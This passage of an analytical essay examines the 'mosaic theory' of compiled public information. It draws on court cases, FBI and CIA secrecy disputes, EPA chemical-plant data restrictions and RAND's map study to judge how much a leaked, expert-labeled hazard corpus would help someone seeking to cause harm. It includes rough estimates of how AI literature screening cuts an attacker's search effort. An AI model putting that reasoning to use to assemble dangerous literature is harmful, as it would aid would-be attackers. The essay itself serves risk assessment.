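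Chief Justice Burger held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whose identities a 1947 statute required the CIA's director to protect. The institutions were not themselves secret sources, but he let the agency withhold their names too, because someone who knew the program could often deduce from a university's name which of its scientists had done the work. This is plausible, since a university may employ only one or two specialists in a narrow field, and the agency had already released descriptions of the projects.

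There was little evidence, however, that anyone could deduce the researchers' names this way. Burger wrote that the record supported the conclusion, but the affidavit he quoted as an example was about harm to the CIA's relations with the institutions, not about anyone deducing names. The agency could have tested the claim directly by giving a historian the released proposals and the names of the 59 institutions, asking for the researchers' names, and counting the correct answers. The court mentioned no such test. The Department of Justice later noted that the case was unusual because the CIA had declassified the disputed information years before. Justices Marshall and Brennan agreed with the outcome but thought Burger had defined a source far too broadly.

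Burger also gave an example close to the problem of labeled text. Suppose the CIA subscribes to an obscure technical journal from Eastern Europe. Anyone can buy the journal and nothing in it is secret, but the fact that well-informed people picked it out of thousands is secret. If the publishers' government learned that the CIA was reading it, the agency might lose a useful source.

### The FBI's test

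The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) apparently tested the theory. In 1982, its director, William Webster, published an article describing a test called Operation Mosaic. The bureau was concerned that people could combine records it had released under the Freedom of Information Act. Webster had also discussed the test in an August 1981 speech to bar association presidents, according to *Operation Mosaic* (Gradecki, 2016), a request for the bureau's files on the subject. The testers used documents the bureau had already released and concluded that a reader could combine harmless details to identify an informant or learn about an investigation.

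Little else about the test is on record. Gradecki dated it to the late 1970s or early 1980s and wrote that the public had seen no details or results. The FBI replied that it had found no matching documents. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of a court ruling on a similar request, puts the operation in the mid-to-late 1970s and describes it as a "research and public relations effort". That description is a reason to want the details, though it doesn't make the result false. A useful account would give the number of documents, who read them, what those readers already knew, and how many people they correctly and incorrectly named as informants.

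Webster warned that a requester might combine released records with personal knowledge as well as with other records. A gangster who remembers which four people were at a meeting may need only one released page about it to work out who talked. In that case, the harm comes from a single document and what its reader already knows, without any compilation.

Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who has filed many requests for FBI records, sued over the missing files. The bureau had given him a "search slip", a spreadsheet staff use to track a search, which listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to his request. It then told him that no records met the request, because the files were either unrelated or legally destroyed. The trial judge accepted this explanation. In *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (December 2019), the D.C. Circuit reversed much of that decision.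 The FBI had not explained how staff decided that files marked responsive were unrelated. It also had not said whether files with blacked-out numbers were unrelated or destroyed, or offered facts to show that any file had been destroyed.

A separate search for "Operation Mosaic" had found five files. Two concerned a human trafficking case involving a business with "Mosaic" in its name. The FBI described the other three only as counterintelligence and organized crime information. Webster had written that the mosaic problem was perhaps greatest in those two areas, so the court sent the case back for the FBI to better explain why the three files were irrelevant. The judges did not find that the bureau was hiding the test, and they did not address whether the test had worked.

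The FBI also used the theory to limit what people could learn about how it handled such requests. In the 2018 ruling, the trial judge let it black out certain file numbers because someone might combine them with other information to learn about its employees. Lawfare reported that in another case that Shapiro and others brought, a judge let the bureau withhold search slips when releasing them might help a skilled requester build a mosaic.

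### Why a mosaic claim is hard to refute

David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) was the first detailed study of the theory. Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid" as an account of how intelligence analysts work. According to *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio segment on his research, the government reasoned that because American analysts can work out adversaries' plans from scattered public details, without spies or satellite images, adversaries can presumably do the same to the United States. Pozen objected to how agencies used the theory in court. He argued that they applied it in ways that were impossible to disprove, open to abuse, and inconsistent with the text and purpose of the Freedom of Information Act.

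An agency tells a judge that item A is harmless alone, but that an adversary might hold some item B that would make it dangerous. The person asking for A can't show that no such B exists. The agency says that it can't describe B, or what A and B would reveal together, without giving the secret away. If nothing bad happens after it withholds A, it can credit the withholding, and it can dismiss harmless releases of similar items by saying that circumstances differ. In *Halkin* the plaintiffs pointed out that the government had admitted, in another man's lawsuit, to acquiring six of his messages. Robb replied that the government could decide each case separately. In *Sims* the CIA had already named 59 institutions, but that made no difference either.

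After the attacks of September 11, 2001, agencies relied on the theory more aggressively. Just Security describes rulings by two appeals courts that accepted it. One let the Justice Department withhold information about hundreds of people detained after the attacks, and the other let the government close immigration hearings for such detainees. The second court reasoned that the evidence officials presented at a hearing could help terrorists avoid detection, and that any gaps in it could show terrorists what investigators had not yet found. Both effects are possible, but if including a fact and leaving it out are equally dangerous, no hearing is safe to open, and the court could not tell a strong claim from a weak one.

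Civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer raised a related objection in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010). He observed that nobody disputes the theory as a statement of fact, since information plainly can gain significance in combination. People dispute it when the government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting private information. Nearly any piece of information could matter in combination, so that possibility alone can't justify keeping a particular piece secret. Jaffer also warned of "a concentration of information in government hands". Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, similarly complained that officials use the theory both to give the public less information and to gather more for themselves.

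The government replies that judges cannot know what an adversary already knows. Haynsworth made this point in 1972, and Burger repeated it in *Sims*. Burger wrote that the CIA's director, unlike judges, knows "the whole picture", and that even explaining why something must stay secret could give a foreign service useful information. This argument is serious because a judge who sees only one piece has no basis for calling it harmless if the danger depends on another.

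But officials don't know what the adversary has either, so they can only estimate B. They know C much better than a judge does, because it is their own secret, but a judge can make up some of the difference by reading the secret file in private, provided that the agency shows enough of it. Silverman, in *National Security and the First Amendment*, describes how a trial judge examined the 168 disputed passages in Marchetti's book. To prove that officials had classified them, the CIA gave him documents with everything blacked out except a paragraph or sentence that matched each passage. He could find only 26 that were classified. (The appeals court later sent the case back and told him to presume that officials had done their job properly.) An agency can't easily justify blacking out the context when its argument for secrecy is that meaning depends on context.

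### The hydrogen bomb article

In each of those disputes, the government held the pieces of information. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a writer said he had used pieces that were open to everyone. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with no security clearance, read unclassified material, interviewed scientists and toured weapons plants to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb kept the public out of decisions about it while hiding little from other countries. The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government asked a court to stop publication.

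Government lawyers argued that the article contained ideas that were not public, which the Atomic Energy Act made secret no matter who had thought of them. They also argued that even public information could be censored once someone had gathered and synthesized it, if the result threatened immediate and irreparable harm. This second argument is about the strongest form of the mosaic theory, because it would let the government stop a private citizen from publishing an account of things he had read in a library.

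In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of Morland's article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering it away from dead ends. He based his ruling mainly on a finding that the article contained important ideas that were not in the public domain, so the ruling doesn't establish that a compilation of purely public facts can be a secret. Morland had also drawn on conversations and visits, not just documents that anyone could look up.

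The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled. In September a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

Morland's article is still better evidence for the mosaic theory than any of the intelligence cases, because someone outside the government did assemble the pieces and the government considered the result dangerous. It also shows why official confirmation matters. Before the lawsuit, a foreign scientist reading Morland would have had one amateur's theory among other published guesses, with no easy way to tell whether it was right. By going to court, the Department of Energy publicly showed that it thought this guess was worth suppressing. Government experts then explained in sworn statements why the article was sensitive, and physicists who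 supported the magazine complained that these statements revealed more than the article did.

Haynsworth had drawn the same distinction in Marchetti's case. He wrote that rumor and speculation about a secret did not count as disclosure, so the government could still stop someone in a position to know from confirming them. Confirmation raises the probability of a claim people have already read, without adding a new one, and lets them stop spending time on the alternatives. If ten published designs look equally plausible, a reliable hint about which one works could save up to nine failed attempts.

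### What kind of collection is a labeled corpus?

A labeled corpus mostly resembles the telephone directory, because developers choose each document for its own content. Li and colleagues' language model, for example, rated each computer-security passage separately. Nobody chose the passages for what they would reveal only in combination. If each document is hazardous by itself, a thief who takes 10,000 of them gains 10,000 hazardous documents, which is aggregation by quantity.

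The labels are more like the CIA's journal subscription. In Lunt's terms, each one is a sensitive association between a paper and a judgment. A label can also serve as confirmation, but how much it confirms depends on who made it. A label from someone who has run a weapons program could confirm that a method works, while one from a graduate student following written instructions, or from software trained on such labels, confirms only that the text looks relevant. Many labels mark only the topic, so a failed technique might receive the same label as a successful one.

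A reader could still combine facts from separate papers to infer something that none of them states. If one article reports that a certain glue melts at 60 degrees and another reports that roofs in a certain city reach 70, a reader of both knows not to use the glue on those roofs. Some scientific papers must fit together in this way, and software that connects facts across documents could find more such pairs than a person would. But this is true of any library. To show that a particular corpus has this problem, someone would have to find such pairs in it.

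An experiment on a harmless subject with a similar literature could separate the explanations. Researchers would write down in advance conclusions that follow from the papers together but that no single paper states. They would then give some readers the whole collection and others a version with a few papers missing. If readers are combining papers to infer conclusions, removing one or two particular papers should make a conclusion unreachable, just as withholding one salary total protects the manager's pay. If only quantity matters, removing any 10 of 100 papers should reduce the benefit to readers by about a tenth.

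A third group would get a search engine and plenty of time, but no collection. Checking whether its members eventually reached the same answers would show whether the collection had revealed something new or only saved work. Comparing labeled and unlabeled versions of the collection would show how much of either effect came from the labels.

The owner of a corpus has all the pieces, knows C, and can run such tests in private, so the excuse that agencies gave in court doesn't apply. The owner still has to guess what a thief would already know, but testing novices and specialists separately would at least put a range on that guess.

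## What happened when governments restricted public data because it had been collected?

In 1999 the US Congress restricted a database about chemical plants but let officials tell the public the facts in it. Congress was concerned about the collection, and it ordered two studies, one of the danger of putting the data on the internet and one of the safety benefits of making it public. Unlike the judges in the mosaic cases, the officials who wrote these studies had to say what compiling the facts added.

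The database grew out of efforts to prevent accidents. After a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed several laws on chemical safety. One required plants that handle large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and made the plans public. By April 2000, about 15,000 plants had filed, according to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000).

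Each plan described hypothetical accidents. In the worst case, the largest amount of a chemical held in a single tank or pipe escapes in nearly still air. The plant reported how far the harm could reach, how many people lived within that distance, and whether the area included places such as schools or parks. Many plants also described a milder, more likely accident. They did not estimate how likely any of these accidents were. Most answers were numbers or ticked boxes on a standard form, which made them easy to store and search.

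The EPA wanted the plans to be easy to find because it was relying partly on publicity to make plants safer, instead of ordering specific precautions. It intended to put the whole database on the internet, as many members of an advisory committee had recommended. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for American plants to attack without leaving a record. The EPA agreed to keep the accident scenarios offline. Officials then realized that the Freedom of Information Act might force the agency to give the electronic database to anyone who asked. Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act.

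### Restricting the form of the data

The act exempted the accident scenarios from the Freedom of Information Act and limited public access for at least a year, while the government studied the risks and benefits and wrote permanent rules. Officials could not give the public the scenario sections of the plans, the EPA's database, or any statewide or national ranking of plants drawn from them. They could still share the same facts in another form. For example, a fire chief could tell a town meeting how far a gas cloud from the local plant might travel, but could not hand out copies of the pages containing that figure.

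The EPA's *Security Notice* (2013), which goes to officials who receive the data, explains this distinction. The standard pages were sensitive because someone could easily compile them into a large database, and the EPA's own database was more sensitive because someone could post it immediately. Each plan also had a prose summary, which until 2004 had to briefly describe the scenarios. Congress left these summaries public because, according to the EPA, their format was poorly suited to building a database.

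Congress was therefore regulating how much work it took to compile the data. In 1999, making a national list from the summaries meant reading thousands of them and typing the figures into a table. A language model can now extract figures from prose quickly, so the same exemption would offer much less protection today.

The restrictions applied only to officials and approved researchers. A plant could publish its own scenarios, and a private citizen who obtained the data could publish it too. An official who deliberately broke the rules faced a fine of up to $5,000 for each plant, with a yearly limit of $1 million.

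### Two studies of one database

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the database would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" for targets. It reasoned that because chemical weapons are hard to make or buy, attacking a plant might look like an easier way to cause mass casualties. Nobody had yet caused a chemical release by attacking a plant in the United States, but police had twice caught domestic groups planning to do so in the previous two years.

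The department ranked the data by how much it would help an attacker. It considered the figures on harm to the surrounding community most dangerous, because someone could use them to compare plants across the country and pick the worst. Information about how a release might happen came next. Information about safety equipment came last, partly because the public could already read about it elsewhere. The most dangerous figures were also the ones that became most useful when collected, because an attacker could learn little about other targets from one plant's figure but could rank all the plants with 15,000.

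The department conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that the other sources were less convenient and that turning them into a list of targets took some technical skill. It also worried that a website would let an attacker get the information anonymously.

Plants covered by the rule had reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. In its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000), the EPA predicted that publishing the scenarios would significantly reduce accidents, though it could not say by how much. Its main precedent was the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose 28%. The agency acknowledged that other causes had contributed, but bad publicity seemed to have led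 some factories to cut their emissions.

The EPA also had evidence that few people request public data when it is inconvenient to get. Roughly 3,200 local planning committees held paper records on about 560,000 sites with hazardous chemicals. Anyone could ask to see the records, but the committees received about 3,500 requests a year, or about one per committee. In contrast, an environmental group's website that ranked factories and explained the health effects of their emissions drew over half a million page views a month.

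Both studies rest on the observation that skilled and motivated people could work out most of the scenarios from other sources, and that everyone else would not bother. The Justice Department concluded that the database would help unskilled attackers, and the EPA concluded that secrecy would keep ordinary neighbors uninformed. The observation supports the EPA's conclusion somewhat more, because inconvenience mainly stops people who care only a little. A parent who is mildly curious about the plant down the road gives up sooner than someone planning a mass killing. Requiring a driver's license is more likely to deter the attacker, who has a strong reason to stay anonymous, than the parent, for whom showing it is little trouble.

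### Ten plants a month

The final rule, issued in August 2000, used both kinds of obstacle. The EPA and Department of Justice's fact sheet *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) describes the limits. The government would open at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors had to show government photo identification and sign a statement about how many plants they had already looked up that month. Each visitor could read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country per calendar month. Visitors could also read the scenarios for all plants in the emergency planning district where they lived or worked, and for any plant outside it whose danger zone reached into the district. They could take handwritten notes but could not copy or remove the pages.

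The rest of each plan would go online, including the scenario data that the agencies thought least useful for choosing a target. People could also enter an address in a separate system to learn whether it might be inside any plant's danger zone. The system did not name the plant but told them which agencies to ask.

At ten plants a month, one person would have needed 125 years to read all 15,000 files. A group of 125 people could have finished in a year, but each would have had to show identification every month. Someone interested in a single plant needed only one visit, so the rule offered almost no protection to a plant that an attacker had already chosen. It did make it hard to compare plants nationwide, which the Justice Department had considered the most dangerous use of the data.

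### Did the restriction help?

No one can show that the restriction prevented an attack. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen several safety rules, the EPA said it knew of no new data linking public access to sensitive plan data with more crime or deliberate releases. The proposal cites a 2021 study of 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites. Excluding transport and pipelines, none was a terrorist attack in North America after the 1970s. This is weak evidence either way. The full database never went online, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had. But such attacks were also absent in the two decades before the law restricted access, and the groups caught in the late 1990s had chosen their targets without the database.

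The evidence of harm is a little better, though most of it concerns lost communication. In 2000 the EPA found that the penalties were having a "chilling effect". Many local officials would not obtain or discuss the scenarios because they feared disclosing something by accident, even though the act punished only deliberate disclosure. The law allowed people to share the facts but restricted the format, and many of those who had to follow it apparently found that distinction hard to understand.

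It is much harder to tell whether the restriction caused accidents. The 1,900 accidents reported in the late 1990s equal about 25 a year for every 1,000 plants. The EPA's more recent figures are about 12 per 1,000 in 2014 and 7 in 2023. The agency may not have counted the same way each time, but the fall is large, and it happened while the most detailed scenarios were kept in reading rooms. Plants evidently can become safer without full publicity. They might have improved faster with it, but there is no comparison group to test this.

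The argument resumed in April 2025, when the EPA took down an online tool for searching data from the plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* criticizes the agency for removing it without notice. The EPA's 2026 proposal would restore a reduced version of the tool. Users could search only by county or plant name and would no longer have a map, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Like the reading rooms, these limits hinder someone looking for a target more than someone checking on a particular plant.

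Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, object on behalf of a group that campaigns for public access to environmental data. They point out that the EPA still relies on a Justice Department study from 2000, although terrorism and the web have both changed greatly since then. They also say the EPA contradicts itself by arguing that a chemical release would be catastrophic enough to justify secrecy while weakening the rules meant to prevent one. That inconsistency doesn't show that the secrecy is mistaken. The objection to the study's age is stronger, because the study's conclusion depended on how hard it was to assemble the same information elsewhere, and that has certainly changed.

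The proposal was still pending in November 2026. That month, The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) described a television station's investigation that included a review of the plans for the 20 largest chemical storage sites around Atlanta. At least 880,000 people live or work within the potential danger zones. Even under the national limit, one person could read 20 plans in two months, so a reporter or anyone else could easily make a small local comparison.

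### RAND counts the useful maps

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal agencies hurriedly removed maps and other data from their websites, with little guidance about what was dangerous. The government's mapping agencies later asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, how much of this information would help an attacker. RAND's study, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), covers geospatial information, which describes where places are or how they are laid out.

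Part of the team imagined attacks on a range of targets to work out what information attackers would need. Others searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs and offices that published geospatial information. From these they selected the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. They also searched more than 2,000 other websites, run by companies, universities, local governments and hobbyists, to see whether they offered the same information.

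The team rated each dataset for usefulness and uniqueness. Information got the highest usefulness rating only if an attack would be impossible without it, and a medium rating if an attacker might benefit from it but could manage without it. For uniqueness, the team considered how many substitutes existed, how much analysis they required, and whether someone could learn the same thing by looking in person. It then combined the two ratings, so a useful dataset with many substitutes scored low.

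RAND's mapping specialists first judged the 629 datasets without consulting the attack specialists, and thought 493 of them (78%) might contain something relevant. After the attack specialists gave their ratings, no dataset was rated high for usefulness and only 36 were rated medium. When the team also took account of substitutes, 4 datasets (less than 1%) remained at medium significance and 66 at low.

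Most of that fall came from judgments about how useful the datasets were, not from whether the information was available elsewhere. People who knew the data well but not the attacks flagged about fourteen times as many datasets as the attack specialists rated at least moderately useful. Anyone who labels documents as hazardous because of their topic could make the same mistake, so a corpus with thousands of "hazardous" labels may contain far fewer documents that would help someone do harm.

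Federal agencies had already withdrawn or locked the four datasets of medium significance. RAND identified 39 withdrawn datasets in all, and none of the other 35 received a medium rating or higher. By this measure, about nine in ten of the withdrawals took little away from an attacker. RAND suggested that the agencies reconsider those withdrawals and also weigh the benefits of public access. For example, boaters need accurate charts and emergency planners need current maps, as Baker, Lachman and colleagues explain in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (2004), a summary of the study.

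One of RAND's examples shows how hard it is to withdraw a fact with many uses. A federal website gave the location of an offshore oil platform. Nautical charts also showed the platform, since ships have to avoid it, and a diving magazine described the water around it. The most detailed pictures of its interior came from an episode of a television drama set there.

These ratings are expert judgments, and nobody tested them by having one team plan an attack with the federal data and another without it. The researchers also could not open two of the four most significant datasets, because the agencies had put them behind passwords. More importantly for compilation, RAND excluded new sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. It rated the datasets one at a time, so its count is weak evidence of how dangerous all 629 are together.

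The study has some bearing on compilation because some of the datasets were already compilations. About 40% of the datasets with medium or low significance were tools for analyzing sites, often by combining several kinds of information. RAND thought that users could reproduce most of these tools with simple analysis of other sources. It also found no compelling evidence that attackers try to choose the best possible target. If that is right, the Justice Department had overestimated the value of its national comparison, because a terrorist who picks a plant where he once worked, or one near his home, doesn't need a ranking of all 15,000.

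### Criminal records and fiber-optic cables

In a 1989 privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, the Supreme Court had already considered the difference between scattered records and a collection. A CBS reporter and a journalists' group had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of a family whose company allegedly had ties to organized crime. The FBI released the records of three members after they died but withheld those of the fourth, Charles Medico. The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so a list of them could not be private.

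Justice Stevens, writing for the court, disagreed. He saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The FBI had compiled such summaries on more than 24 million people. Stevens observed that if the summary had been freely available, the journalists would have had no reason to sue for it. He called the protection that scattered records give a person "practical obscurity". All nine justices agreed that the FBI could withhold the record, but two objected to his broad rule for such cases.

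Stevens thus treated the effort that a compilation saves its users as decisive, though Quist rejected it as a ground for secrecy. The two positions are easier to reconcile when one considers who might do the harm. Quist was concerned with determined foreign governments, while Medico had more to fear from idle curiosity. Thousands of employers and neighbors might look up a man's old arrest if it took a minute, but hardly any would visit courthouses in several states to find it.

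In the early 2000s Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, used public sources to map the fiber-optic cables that carry American communications, along with the businesses and industries that depend on them. He then used mathematical methods to look for the links whose loss would do the most damage. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2003 that the result alarmed government and industry officials. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, suggested that Gorman hand in his dissertation, get his grade and then burn it. The university agreed to keep the detailed data secure, and Gorman planned to publish only general findings.

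Gorman's map could show that a bank would lose its connection if a certain cable failed. Separate public records of the cable's route and the bank's address do not show this. The map therefore did more than save people a search, and it was more like the salary totals that reveal a manager's pay than a telephone directory. A year later, RAND thought that restricting most location data would barely slow an attacker, but it made an exception for this kind of data, which could reveal unexpected weak points such as a bottleneck in a power or telecommunications network.

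His work also showed that an outsider, in this case a student, could make the compilation. Officials who want to restrict a compilation usually have to guess whether someone else could make it. Restricting his copy could delay the next person but could not stop someone with similar skills and access to the same sources. The delay might still have been worthwhile if companies used the time to lay backup cables.

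### Compared with what?

Judging any of these collections means comparing it with what a determined person could assemble without it, and that depends on who the person is. The Justice Department assumed an attacker with little technical skill, whom a finished database would help greatly. RAND assumed a flexible attacker who could visit the site, read trade journals and change his plans, and it found that most public data gave him little. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but almost any collection looks dangerous if the assumed attacker is weak enough and harmless if he is capable enough. Anyone who claims that a collection adds risk therefore needs to specify the attacker's skill and how much time he has.

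It makes sense to assume that weapons builders are determined, because someone who would give up after a week of searching in a library is unlikely to complete a project that takes months of difficult work. Practical obscurity should therefore protect the public from weapons builders less well than it protected Medico from nosy neighbors. It may still help early on, when a person is only casually considering the idea and an easy start might encourage him to continue.

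The comparison also goes out of date. RAND's researchers looked for substitutes on the web in 2002, and the Justice Department was writing at a time when a list of 15,000 plants was hard to assemble from prose. The fair comparison for a labeled corpus is with the search engines, published reviews and AI models that readers have now, and its owner would have to repeat it as those tools improve.

The 1999 act also gives the owner a precedent for protecting only the labels. Congress forbade officials to publish rankings of the plants but did not try to make the facts about each plant secret. A severity grade on a paper serves a similar purpose to a plant's place in a ranking.

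## What does a labeled collection give a reader that the scattered documents do not?

Someone who wants to learn a dangerous subject from published papers has to find them, judge whether any important ones are missing, work out which matter most, and decide how far to trust that judgment. An expert-labeled corpus could save effort on all four tasks. Cheap AI search now saves much of the same effort, so what the corpus still adds depends on which tasks AI search does badly.

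### The cost of searching

A simple formula gives the cost of finding papers:

searching effort = (documents wanted × time to read one) ÷ share of search results that are relevant

Suppose a reader wants 100 relevant papers and takes one minute to check each search result. If 1 result in 10,000 is relevant, he has to check a million results, which takes 16,667 hours, or about 8 years of full-time work. If 1 in 100 is relevant, he checks 10,000 results in about 167 hours, or four weeks. If he steals a corpus in which every paper is relevant, he needs 100 minutes.

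The same corpus therefore saves one reader eight years and a second reader four weeks. The difference comes from the share of search results that are relevant, which depends heavily on how well the reader searches. A specialist knows the technical terms and the main authors, while a novice types everyday words and gets news stories.

These numbers are invented, but a good search can do far better than 1 in 10,000. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) review research on automating literature reviews. Their search, designed with a librarian's help, returned 42,981 records, of which 1,819, or about 1 in 24, looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. At that rate, a reader would have 100 papers after about 39 hours. This is a favorable case, because papers that would really help someone build a weapon are presumably rarer than papers on an ordinary research topic. Still, having the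 corpus would probably save a competent searcher weeks rather than years.

The formula also depends on the reader being able to recognize a relevant paper. A novice might spend an hour on a paper and still misjudge it, and more hours wouldn't help him much. Labels can point him to relevant papers that he wouldn't recognize by searching on his own.

### When reading costs almost nothing

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the price of AI screening. Three systems, each running on three language models, sorted 5,614 titles and abstracts about infectious diseases by relevance, at a cost of $0.13 to $1.22 per 1,000 records. At those prices, checking the million results in the eight-year example would cost $130 to $1,220. Paying a person $30 an hour to do it would cost $500,000.

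Software makes mistakes, though, and false alarms matter a lot when relevant papers are rare. The averages that Xue and colleagues published imply that their system, using the cheapest of the three models, kept about 89% of the relevant records and about one in six of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, a reader searching a million records for 100 relevant ones would still have to look through about 164,000 irrelevant records.

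*Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Cao, 2025) reported better results for otto-SR, a system that screens papers for medical reviews. It kept 96.7% of relevant papers and correctly rejected 97.9% of irrelevant ones. Human reviewers working in the usual way kept 81.7% of the relevant papers and rejected about the same share of irrelevant ones as otto-SR. With otto-SR's error rates, the million records would shrink to 97 relevant papers and about 21,000 irrelevant ones. Checking those by hand would take about 350 hours, or about two months of work instead of eight years.

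The reader could also pay for a second AI pass over the full texts. Xue and colleagues had models extract details from whole papers for 0.25 to 3 cents each, so 21,000 papers would cost roughly $50 to $650. This would leave far fewer papers if the second pass didn't repeat the mistakes of the first. Both error rates may be too high for this example because they were measured on search results. Irrelevant papers in search results tend to resemble relevant ones, whereas most papers in a random million would be easy to reject.

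Cao also reported that otto-SR had redone and updated 12 published medical reviews in two days, which he equated with about 12 years of human work. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) points out that this figure assumes one year per review. According to a later summary of the project, also called *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the 12 reviews involved 146,276 records. By the formula, one person spending a minute on each record would need about 1.2 years. Most of the 12 years must therefore be other work, or time that reviewers spent waiting. The saving on searching alone was much smaller than 12 years, though still more than a year of tedious reading.

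A corpus that includes full texts also spares the reader from having to obtain them. In two trial reviews, Xue and colleagues' system failed to get about 16% of the papers it tried to retrieve in one and 20% in the other. A reader with access to a university library could probably fill most of those gaps, so including full texts helps mainly readers without such access.

### Knowing that little is missing

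A reader who has found 100 papers doesn't know whether there are 110 or 1,000. AI research agents, which plan and run their own searches, are poor at finding out. In *SeekerGym*, Kim (2026) tested whether they could recover the passages of a Wikipedia article or a machine-learning survey, assuming that such a document covers its topic well. The best methods found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages and 29.2% of the survey passages. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found only 21% of the papers that experts cited in their surveys. Newer agents reached 25% at most, mainly by listing more papers.

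A patient reader can do much better than an agent by downloading a large pool of papers and screening every one, so a complete corpus may be less valuable than these results suggest. Zabaleta and Lin screened papers this way with a combination of AI models and human checking. They set the models to catch every relevant record in a test sample, which still cut the human work by about 90%. They then checked 500 of the 36,816 records that the models had rejected and found two relevant ones. If that rate holds, the models missed about 147 relevant records and the review found roughly 93% of them all. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two records, but it is far above the earlier 21%.

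People also struggle to make a collection complete. *What works in conservation?* searched for studies of farming practices that encourage natural pest control. Its searches returned 33,852 studies, and it estimated from a benchmark list that these included only about 56% of the relevant literature.

Completeness matters most to the people who build filters, because any dangerous document they miss stays in the training text. Someone trying to do harm may need only one method that works. He might want to know that no better one exists, but RAND's researchers found no compelling evidence that attackers look for the best option. A corpus made to train a filter may also be incomplete, because its makers can stop once they have enough varied examples for the software to learn from.

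### Knowing which papers matter

Sorting papers by topic is easier for software than picking out the few that matter. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find the earlier papers that had inspired a piece of research, which is closer to judging importance than to matching a topic. An ordinary search tool had 70% of the right papers in its top 100 results, and the agents found almost none of the others. The agents also left many of the right papers they found out of their final rankings. A severity grade would help software pick out the papers that matter by moving them to the top of the list.

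The models that Zabaleta and Lin tested also had trouble extracting papers' findings. They were 97% accurate on the year of publication, but the strongest recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that human readers had noted and 25% of the limitations. All 22 were models that anyone can download, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better, so the gap between sorting papers and judging them may be closing. Relying on a model's judgment is still a problem for a reader who can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

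In the conservation study, which gives only a rough guide, the experts' assessment took 0.2 of just over three person-years of work, or about 7%. The experts could work quickly because other people had already summarized the evidence. AI has greatly reduced the labor needed for the other 93%. The assessment still takes a few weeks of an expert's attention, which someone with bad intentions may not be able to get with money alone. By Quist's measure of person-years, those weeks count for very little, but they fit his idea of added value well.

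Expert opinion on which material is dangerous is also scarce. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which biological data posed meaningful risks, so some were making their best guess. If well-funded companies have to guess, a novice would learn something from experts' labels.

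An expert's label can also serve as confirmation, as the government's lawsuit did for Morland's article. A reader who doubts a model's list of ten papers may hesitate to spend a month on any of them, but an expert's name on the same list could persuade him to start.

### Drawing attention to public facts

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists ways that true information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary "faces a vast search task" because there are so many ways to do harm, and that pointing to the most promising ones makes the search much easier.

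The papers in a labeled corpus pose the same data and idea hazards as they did when scattered. Gathering them adds an attention hazard, and grading them by severity increases it. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. Labels likewise become more useful to an enemy as they become more accurate. Bostrom catalogued possible harms but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are.

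*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) proposes judging a piece of information by how much it adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what is already widely available. It argues that this depends on who the adversaries are. A few sophisticated adversaries probably already know an easily discovered fact or will soon work it out, so sharing it adds little risk and helps defenders. But publicizing the same fact can be dangerous when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, because many of them would never have worked it out.

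Lewis and colleagues don't discuss compilations, but by their reasoning a leaked corpus would be more dangerous if many novices obtained it than if a rival state's laboratory did.

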